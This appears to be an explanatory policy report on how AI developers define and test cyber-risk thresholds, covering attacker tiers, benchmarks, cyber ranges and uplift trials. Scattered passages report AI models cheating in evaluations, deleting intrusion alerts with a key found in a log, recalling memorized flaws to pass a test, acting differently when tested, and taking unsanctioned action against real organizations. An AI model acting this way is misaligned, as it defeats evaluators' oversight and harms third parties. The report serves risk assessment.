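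Amazon's baseline is other "publicly available research or tools", which could include a rival's free model. Meta's baseline is partly a price. Its thresholds rest on threat scenarios, reproduced in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), in which a model can do the job for significantly less than black-market services charge, or in a short time. Prices can at least be observed, but they would fall if the sellers started using AI, and each new model would then have to be cheaper still to count. Both baselines allow the "risk creep" that the Forum warned of in 2025.

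### RAND's five categories of attacker

The best-known scale of attackers comes from RAND, an American research organization. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts cyber operations into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them.

| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with broad security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
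| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | About 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | About 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

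The categories describe operations, so one organization can run operations in several categories. A state intelligence service that assigns one officer to a minor target for two weeks is running something like an OC2 operation. The maximum budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, so the amount of help that counts as "one category of uplift" varies.

RAND designed the scale to work out how well AI companies must protect their model weights from theft, and companies mostly use it for that. Each category has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in 2026 Google DeepMind adopted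 a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government.

None of the six companies used RAND's categories to define which attackers its model must not help, though the categories would suit that purpose. A company could set its threshold at a model that lets one person with $10,000 and a few weeks do what otherwise takes ten professionals, several months and $1 million. That threshold would be far more specific than "material uplift for a moderately skilled actor". The categories would work less well for the most capable attackers, because a state's advantages include legal cover and access to communications networks, which a model cannot supply.

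### Amazon, Microsoft and Magic name the attacker

A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it gives a moderately skilled actor material help in discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating the writing and use of exploits for them. Amazon's example of such an actor is someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. The criminal in the power company example roughly fits that description, so the model in that example would probably cross the threshold unless public tools could have found and exploited the same flaw.

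Microsoft's framework has four levels. At the medium level, a model partly automates tasks such as phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords) for a low-skilled attacker. At the high level, it meaningfully helps a low- to medium-skilled attacker carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by discovering new zero-days or developing complex malicious software. The model in the power company example would probably qualify as high, because it helped the criminal get as far as the substation controls.

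A model reaches Microsoft's critical level if it meaningfully helps a low-skilled attacker exploit "major vulnerabilities" or enables a well-resourced expert to develop and carry out novel strategies against hardened targets. The Frontier Model Forum observes that company frameworks generally leave out such highly skilled attackers, although these attackers may be capable of the greatest harm.

Microsoft's levels partly overlap. Helping a medium-skilled attacker find a serious zero-day counts as high, while helping a low-skilled attacker exploit one could count as critical. Assessors could therefore place the same model at either level, depending on which attacker they had in mind, and Microsoft's framework does not define where low skill ends.

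Magic, a start-up that builds AI coding tools, came closer than any of the others to a numerical threshold. According to Jackson and colleagues, its 2024 policy described a model that gives "a talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure after spending three months and $1 million on compute. It also covered a model that makes discovering new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert.

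Magic's numbers make some disputes easier to settle. If an expert team normally spends $400,000 to find a certain kind of flaw, the model would have to cut the cost to $40,000 to reach the threshold. But "substantial chance" could mean 10% or 60%, and the student, who has the skills of a lone attacker and the budget of a crime syndicate, does not match any RAND category. The $1 million limit would also cover more attacks as computing became cheaper. A model that needed $3 million of compute to break into a power grid would be below Magic's threshold in its first year, but might cross it two years later even if the model had not changed.

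### OpenAI and Meta name the task

OpenAI published its two current cyber thresholds in April 2025 with *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Both describe the model's capabilities rather than the attacker. A model reaches "High" if it removes the obstacles that limit the scale of cyber operations, either by running whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

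Leaving the attacker out of the critical threshold makes sense because the user's skill hardly matters if the model needs only a sentence about what to attack. This reasoning is weaker for the high threshold, because a model can automate the search for flaws and still produce results that only a specialist could use. OpenAI's wording does not distinguish that model from one a novice could use.

The model in the power company example would probably reach High, because it discovered and exploited a useful flaw. The incident alone would not show that it had reached Critical, since the criminal took part throughout and the model broke into only one company.

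OpenAI's Critical threshold and the oversight clause in SB 53 both concern attacks that need little human direction. OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while SB 53's clause depends on how an attacker uses it. A model that can carry out such attacks alone is Critical under OpenAI's framework even if everyone who misuses it supervises every step.

OpenAI applied this threshold in August 2026 to Astra, then an upcoming model. Based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities. The threshold did not require OpenAI to forecast deaths or financial losses, or to decide who might misuse the model.

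On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had responded by requiring its strictest security for work involving Astra. A significant number of those workloads were still on hold until they met the new standard. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, although it attributed the slowdown partly to the Hugging Face breach in July. A task threshold can therefore cause substantial delays for a developer before it releases a model.

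The same announcement said that OpenAI needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which Axios dates to 2023. By then, one weakness of company thresholds had become obvious. They depend on the skill of the attacker a model helps, and there is no such attacker when a model breaks into another company's systems during its developer's own tests.

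Meta calls its thresholds "outcomes", but two of the three describe technical achievements. Cyber 1 is a break-in at a corporate network with best-practice protection, automated from start to finish. Cyber 2 is automatically finding and reliably exploiting critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can find and fix them. Jackson and colleagues report that the scenario behind Cyber 2 involves flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more, on average, to find. The break-in in the power company example would not show that the model had reached Cyber 1, because the model guided a person through the attack. Whether it reached Cyber 2 would depend on how hard the flaw was to find.

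METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sets a more precise task threshold. A model reaches it if it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The expert is only a measure of how hard the challenges are, so the threshold mentions a skill level without identifying whom the model would help.

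### Anthropic moved cyber out of its main policy

Anthropic's January 2026 wording also defined danger mainly by task. It covered a model able to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", with examples such as complex malicious software and large, hard-to-detect network intrusions. Anthropic replaced the policy containing this wording in February.

Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect from July 8, 2026, has four capability thresholds, none of which covers cyberattacks. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that might sabotage the organizations relying on them, and one covers automated research. Anthropic addresses cyber risk in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with SB 53. The framework sorts models into tiers of cyber capability. Jackson and colleagues note that these tiers reflect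 the novelty and persistence of attacks and the extent of automation.

The chemical and biological thresholds in Anthropic's policy show that a company can describe an attacker carefully. One concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The other concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of top international programs. A model meets the second threshold if it lets such a team develop a novel weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A cyber threshold could similarly describe a criminal group and the scarce expert it would otherwise have to hire.

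Anthropic still addresses cyber risk despite the missing threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, has a separate chapter on cyber evaluations. The company added cyber safeguards to Fable 5.1, the public configuration, and limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organizations. But the voluntary policy does not state what level of cyber ability leads to such restrictions.

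Other developers had no cyber threshold when Jackson and colleagues surveyed them in January 2026. xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy" and planned to add thresholds later, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without specifying a threshold.

### Thresholds that fall back on harm

Under the version of Google DeepMind's threshold that was current in January 2026, a model reaches "cyber uplift level 1" if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale". How much uplift is enough depends entirely on the harm that would follow. Despite the word "uplift", this is not an attacker-skill threshold, because it doesn't specify an attacker.

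"Expected harm" is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, so this is a risk threshold without the figures. In the power company example, the model added an average of $30 million in damage a year, assuming 50 attempts. If "severe" meant $1 billion a year, the model would reach the threshold once criminals made about 1,670 attempts a year, even if its abilities stayed the same. To apply the threshold, a developer would have to predict how criminals will behave, as with a statutory damage threshold.

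Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists cyber as a misuse risk. According to a note added to a Google DeepMind (2025) post, this version introduced "tracked capability levels" in certain domains from April 17, 2026. These levels lead to assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. The earlier warning is useful, but "significant" and "severe" both need definitions.

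Meta's third threshold, Cyber 3, is also defined by harm. It covers "widespread economic damage" through large-scale fraud, such as scams in which criminals spend weeks building a relationship with the victim before asking for money. It doesn't include a dollar figure. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, uses both a task and a harm in its definition, which covers automated attacks that could cause "critical damage".

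Company frameworks often describe harm in vague words. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. They judged only the text of the frameworks, so a company with a precise internal limit that its framework left out would still have scored badly.

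A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework is meant to prevent harm on this scale, but its High and Critical thresholds describe the abilities that OpenAI looks for in a model.

OpenAI's thresholds are far higher than SB 53's. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's casualty threshold is about 40 times SB 53's, and its dollar threshold is about 200 times SB 53's. An attack that destroyed $50 billion of property and met SB 53's other conditions would be a catastrophe under that law, at 50 times its dollar threshold, but would reach only a quarter of OpenAI's.

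OpenAI's definition is broader in other respects. Lost sales are "economic damage", so the $1.7 billion blackout in the earlier example would count in full, although that is still less than 1% of $200 billion. OpenAI also does not require a single incident, so many small attacks could in principle add up to severe harm, though reaching $200 billion would take more than 33,000 break-ins at $6 million each.

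OpenAI says in the footnote that its safeguards also address many smaller harms, and that it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention. The threshold therefore does not imply that OpenAI would accept a $100 billion attack. Still, a developer that assessed only harms above that threshold would miss most of the harms that California calls catastrophic.

Anthropic acknowledges the same mismatch. Its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the term's plain meaning, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves SB 53's thresholds to separate compliance documents. A company can therefore define catastrophe one way in its voluntary policy and use a much lower threshold to comply with state law.

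### What naming the attacker adds

Naming an attacker is useful mainly because it shows who gains from a model and roughly how many of them there are. Suppose one model raises the success rate of novices from 1% to 3%, and another raises the success rate of state services from 40% to 45%. If novices make 3,000 attempts a year and each success does $100,000 of damage, the first model adds 3,000 × 0.02 × $100,000, or $6 million, in expected damage a year. If state services make only 20 attempts a year but each success does $500 million of damage, the second adds 20 × 0.05 × $500 million, or $500 million. A threshold that mentions only "uplift" doesn't distinguish between the two models.

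The invented figures also show the risk of concentrating on unskilled attackers, as most frameworks that mention skill do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that experts might matter less because they may gain less from the tools at first and may pay more attention to international norms. The first reason weakens as models approach expert ability, and the second seems doubtful for some governments. Novices are numerous, however, and the Forum leaves open how to count uplift that is small for each of them but large enough in total to overwhelm defenders.

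Identifying the attacker also helps a developer choose safeguards. For weapons that people with basic training could make, Anthropic recommends that developers show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For novel weapons, the safeguards must also withstand well-resourced groups that might steal the model. Likewise, in hacking, an identity check may stop a teenager from using a model, but an intelligence service can set up a company that passes it.

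There is evidence that AI has helped unskilled attackers. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organizations in a month, demanding ransoms of up to $500,000. The agent scanned for weak points, stole data and wrote the ransom notes. A threshold for help to low-skilled attackers is meant to cover this kind of case, which a threshold for novel attacks on hardened targets might miss.

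### One tier can hold very different attackers

The most serious objection to attacker tiers is that people with the same skill can differ in almost everything else that determines the damage. RAND's OC3 contains both a crime syndicate and an insider. An employee of the power company who already has a password does not need a zero-day, but might need a model to explain the substation controls. A syndicate might need the zero-day but not the explanation. A single measurement of uplift for "OC3 attackers" would average these two different kinds of help.

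In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in it.

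The tasks that attackers gave the model were more informative. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network) had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 scored 100, although it used only 30 recognized attack techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Its operators stood out because they had built a system that let the model chain the techniques together with little help.

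This evidence weakens the case for using skill alone, but not conclusively. Claude graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. More importantly, the risk score does not measure uplift, because Guru and colleagues did not observe what the same people could do without the model. A novice and an expert could have equal scores even if the expert would have succeeded without the model. Guru and colleagues also report that removing skill from the score barely changes the ranking of accounts, but this is weak support because skill was only one of several components.

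The findings support thresholds that describe both the attacker and the task, as Amazon's does. "A moderately skilled actor" covers too many people to be useful alone, and "finding zero-days" doesn't specify who could use them. Adding the attacker's time, money and existing access, as RAND does for operations, would narrow the tier further. But each added detail gives a developer another way to argue that its model falls just outside the definition, for instance because the attacker needed four months instead of three.

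## Whether attacker-skill thresholds can be tested before release

The main argument for attacker-skill thresholds is that a developer can test a model against them before anyone gets hurt. It assumes that a developer can turn an attacker tier into a set of tasks, that testers can score a model on those tasks, and that the score predicts how much real attackers in the tier would gain. In the power company example, testers would build a copy of the company's network and count how often the model gets from the office machines to the substation controls. They would use that count to estimate how much the model would help a moderately skilled criminal.

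There is good evidence that testers can score models. But they can only partly translate attacker-skill tiers into test tasks, and they still rely mostly on judgment to infer from a model's score how much the model would help an attacker.

### Turning an attacker tier into tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades its shorter cyber tasks by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels. A "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, knows computers but has little security experience. An apprentice has roughly one to three years of security experience, a practitioner three to ten, and an expert more than ten. The 70 tasks that AISI uses to compare models over time include 25 at apprentice level but only 8 at expert level.

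OpenAI graded its capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden string, as high-school, collegiate or professional level. An in-house expert assigned the levels by hand, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), so another expert might have assigned different ones.

Like METR's eight-hour challenges, both scales measure how hard a task is, not whom the model would help. A model that can solve expert tasks will probably help an apprentice more than a model that can't. But a task's difficulty rating doesn't show how much skill the apprentice needs to direct the model, check its work or notice when it is stuck.

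RAND's attacker tiers specify people, time and money as well as skill. Testers can simulate a budget by limiting how much computing the model may use. At advertised prices, each run of AISI's longest tests costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. An amateur with $1,000, RAND's lowest budget, could therefore afford 11 runs with Claude or 840 with DeepSeek, although DeepSeek gets less far in the tests.

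OpenAI also derived its tasks from past attacks that had caused severe harm. It found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose a benchmark for each skill. This method is sounder than picking hard puzzles because it starts from what attackers have needed. But the benchmarks are narrower than the skills, since capture-the-flag challenges follow scripted paths and leave out phishing, cover stories and opponents who adapt.

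Meta translates its threshold into a testable ability more loosely. The table that Jackson and colleagues reproduce lists solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional's level as the ability that would enable an automated break-in at a well-protected company. A model could solve those challenges without ever having faced a security team. Jackson and colleagues object that many industry thresholds rely solely on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have only weak links to empirical evidence.

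### What models score

AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at them.

AISI also measures a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above that trend. Leaving out any single model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate tests of software engineering imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, so the trend doesn't seem to be specific to AISI's tasks. The horizons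 themselves are less certain, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

Evaluators use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can chain many steps into one attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test represents an attacker who has bought a password better than one who still has to break in. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

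Vulnerability and exploit benchmarks test whether a model can find or exploit flaws in a single piece of software. The results below come from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models: OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic's for Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Models receive much more help on some benchmarks than on others, so a score of 90% on one may be less impressive than 45% on another.

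| Benchmark | What the model receives | What counts as success | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | A general description of a known flaw in open-source software (1,507 tasks) | Reproducing the flaw in one attempt | Mythos Preview 83%, Opus 4.6 67% |
| CVE-Bench | Remote access to a web application, without its source code or a description of the flaw (34 tasks) | Finding and exploiting the flaw | GPT-5.3-Codex 90%, GPT-5.2-Codex 87% |
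| ExploitBench | A known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the source code and the fix (41 tasks) | Up to 16 steps toward running any code the attacker likes, over five attempts | GPT-6 Astra 100% |
| SRE-Bench | A compiled program without its source code (262 tasks) | Meeting all six objectives, with four tries | GPT-6 Astra 99.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Source code for software like that in OpenAI's own systems, nearly all with undisclosed flaws (22 tasks) | Retrieving a hidden flag | GPT-6 Astra 45.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 4.5% |

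A score based on only a few attempts is imprecise. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If a threshold required a model to take over the network half the time, these ten attempts would not show whether Mythos Preview had crossed it.

Test results also depend on the rule for counting a pass. On OpenAI's simulated networks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model that succeeds in 5% of trials has a 56% chance of passing, since 1 − 0.95^16 is about 0.56. This rule is reasonable for attackers who can keep trying unnoticed, but it would overstate the danger if the first failed attempt set off an alarm.

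### How developers decided that a model had crossed the line

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on February 5, 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It had set a pass mark, which it calls a canary threshold, on each of three benchmarks: professional capture-the-flag challenges, CVE-Bench, and OpenAI's own simulated networks. Earlier models had each missed at least one, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, and that excelling on the three benchmarks was "necessary but not sufficient". It added safeguards because it could no longer rule High out.

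OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the operational consistency needed for High. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 challenges run three times each, that gap is about 3 runs out of 102. The gap was wider on the simulated networks, where GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12. In one of those 12, the model had to work out without being told that a server was running a modified program, then find a copy, take it apart and exploit it.

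On the 11 OpenAI scenarios that both models attempted, GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten and GPT-5.2 Thinking solved seven. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, got the opposite ranking. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of Irregular's network attack challenges and 72% of its vulnerability challenges, while GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 100% and 80%. Irregular ran the two models in different software, which may explain some of the disagreement. But an assessor with only Irregular's results would have had little reason to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High but not GPT-5.2 Thinking, as OpenAI did.

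Irregular also reported that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, its test of long, multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* still concludes that the model gives a notable boost, particularly to "moderately skilled operators", and helps highly skilled ones with specific subtasks. An attacker-skill threshold requires this kind of conclusion, but Irregular tested the model alone, and its experts judged from the model's performance which people it would help.

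In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners who would use it for defense, although its main policy had no cyber threshold. The system card's cyber chapter attributes the restriction to the improvement in the model's capabilities. The most telling evidence came from attempts to exploit flaws in a real browser, Firefox 147. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned the task into a formal test of 250 trials, starting from 50 groups of crashes, and Mythos Preview succeeded reliably. Almost every success used the same two flaws, so the results were less varied than a reader might expect from 250 trials. Across that test and a second version without those two flaws, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited one. The test also left out the sandbox, the layer that normally confines a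 browser's code.

Outside testers told Anthropic that Mythos Preview could independently attack small company networks with weak security. It failed to complete a test range that simulated industrial equipment, a result that would matter a great deal to a power company. It also found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 rests on stronger evidence, because its experts tested the model on real, widely used products. They gave it the goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and could intervene only for safety and to validate results. Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox in 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to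 full control within 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the model meets the Critical threshold, the first time the company has said this of any model.

It is debatable whether Astra meets the threshold that OpenAI relied on, which requires working zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts described success against one browser and one operating system. Irregular found serious new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases with Astra's help, and the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's hardest suite. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a *fully* hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges. Two careful assessors could read "many" and "hardened" differently and reach opposite conclusions from these results. Given the harm a mistake could cause, OpenAI was right to choose the stricter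 category.

Anthropic's later cards compare models with one another. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was far better than Claude Opus 4.8 at developing exploits but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Fable 5, the configuration with cyber safeguards, performs about as well as Opus 4.8 because requests that its filters identify as cyber work go to that older model. Anthropic then found that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5. Such comparisons show that a new model needs at least the precautions of the last one, but they can't show which attackers it would help.

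### Undefended targets

The networks in these tests are easier to attack than most real ones. AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In the power company example, the staff noticed the break-in within hours and disconnected the machines, but the same attack would have counted as a success on an AISI-style range.

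The few tests that involve defenses give different results. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex had to get past software that detects intruders. It first succeeded by finding a key in a log file and using it to delete the alerts, but it failed after OpenAI closed that gap. In Irregular's evasion challenges, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 53% of the time and GPT-6 Astra, seven months later, 52%. Over the same period, the success rate in vulnerability research rose from 72% to 100%. The sets of challenges may not be identical, but these results show no sign that models have improved as fast at hiding from defenders as at finding flaws.

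One reply is that many real targets are barely defended either. A small water utility may have no one watching its network at night, and the existing ranges are fairly realistic for attacks on such targets. This answers the objection for thresholds about weak targets, but not for thresholds that specify "hardened" ones. AISI is building ranges with monitoring and real-time response, which would help. But more realistic tests can also be more dangerous. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

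### Weak elicitation and false passes

A model can score below its real ability because of how it was tested. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task when it calculates time horizons. It admits that this understates what models can do, because it allows 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and recent models were still improving at that limit. A criminal trying to break into a power company will not stop at AISI's limit. Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test, which makes a low score weaker evidence that a model is safe.

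A test result can also soon be out of date, because a later version of a model may be more capable even if its name hasn't changed. The first checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview that AISI tested never completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. A later checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6.

Weak elicitation makes models look less capable than they are. A model that fails a test may only have needed more time or better tools, but one that passes has still shown at least some of the ability. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard is therefore sensible.

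High scores can also mislead. On one ExploitBench task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw from its training and used that. OpenAI suspected that such memories had inflated the perfect score, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and found two previously unknown flaws. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Some of this cheating is itself worrying, since a real attacker would use a password left in a log, but it isn't the skill the test was supposed to measure. Testers therefore need to read what the model did as well as count its successes.

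### Saturated benchmarks

Benchmarks quickly become too easy to measure further gains in capability. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, in all ten trials. It also completed all six of AISI's tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. In February 2026, OpenAI used CVE-Bench to help decide that GPT-5.3-Codex should be rated High, but by September it had retired the benchmark as saturated. A statute that named a benchmark could be out of date before its first reporting deadline.

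Saturation also hides differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that early comparisons used tests on which GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored near the maximum, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Newer benchmarks, including ExploitBench, showed the difference.

Saturation is less of a problem for a threshold, however, than for a ranking. If a developer sets the danger line at professional-level capture-the-flag skill, a perfect score clearly shows that the model has reached it. The difficulty is writing a harder test for the next threshold before a model reaches that one too. OpenAI's experts avoided this problem by using current commercial software as the test. Such a test cannot saturate in the same way because the software's makers keep fixing it, but each trial takes days of expert supervision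 and the target differs slightly from one trial to the next.

### A baseline that moves

Uplift also depends on what the attacker could do without the model, and that changes whenever somebody releases another one.

AISI's comparison shows how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on the shorter tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February, and about as well on the cyber ranges as Opus 4.5 had in November 2025. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but complied when asked a few more times.

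In the earlier example, counting a rival's model in the baseline cut a new model's uplift from ten points to one. With a lag this short, a free model could cause such a drop within months of a closed model's release. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

One argument for letting the baseline move is that holding back a model that adds almost nothing to what criminals can already download would burden its users without protecting anyone. This argument applies only once the free model exists, and closed models usually come first. AISI does not know whether open models will match the latest jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly as they matched earlier ones. A company that expects them to could discount harm that attackers cannot yet cause with open models.

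A developer could mostly resolve the choice of baseline by publishing two measurements of how much its model helps attackers, one relative to the tools available on a fixed date and one relative to the best model available on the day of release. The first shows how the total danger is growing, and the second shows what this release adds. Both require tests with human participants, the area where evidence is most limited.

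### From a model's score to an attacker's gain

The direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, in which researchers recruit people of a given skill, let some of them use the model, and compare their results with those of the rest. The cyber evidence in the system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex, Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra shows only what the models did by themselves.

Biologists have more experience with such trials, and their results suggest that uplift should not be inferred from a test score. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, collects the earlier studies. A 2024 exercise with 15 teams found no significant uplift from adding a language model to web search, and neither did an Anthropic trial with 30 experts the same year. A later trial found a 2.53-fold improvement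 with Claude Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold improvement with Claude Sonnet 4.

The type of task seems to affect how much AI helps novices at least as much as the choice of model does. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it on biology problems that could be solved at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet or the leading models of the time. The models gave no significant uplift on the main measure and a modest benefit on intermediate steps.

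The best reason to trust cyber scores more than biological ones is that hacking happens at a computer, so it may resemble the first of these studies more than the second. But unlike the problems in a biology quiz, defenders can respond to an attacker, for example by changing passwords. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government article on using frontier models for cyber defense, makes the same point about defenders' use of AI, that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real-world use.

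A cyber trial is feasible in principle. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes one for repairing software. Each participant fixes two flawed programs by hand and two with a language model, has 30 minutes for each, and may search the web throughout. Hidden tests catch repairs that only appear to work. Comparing each participant's results with and without the model reduces the noise from differences in skill. The same design would suit attacks on a simulated power company.

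Testing is hardest for skilled attackers, because few can be recruited and the effects may be small. By a standard calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 100 people in each group to detect a rise in success rate from 2% to 12% among middling criminals, if each person attacked one target. It would need about 1,500 in each group to detect the rise from 40% to 45% in the earlier example of state services, even though that rise added far more expected damage than the novices' gain. Giving each person many targets would reduce the number of people needed, but nobody is likely to assemble enough expert attempts for a routine release.

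Trials can also be too slow. The laboratory study ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. Cyber time horizons are doubling in under five months, so by the time a trial on that schedule published its results, attackers would have already stopped using the models it tested.

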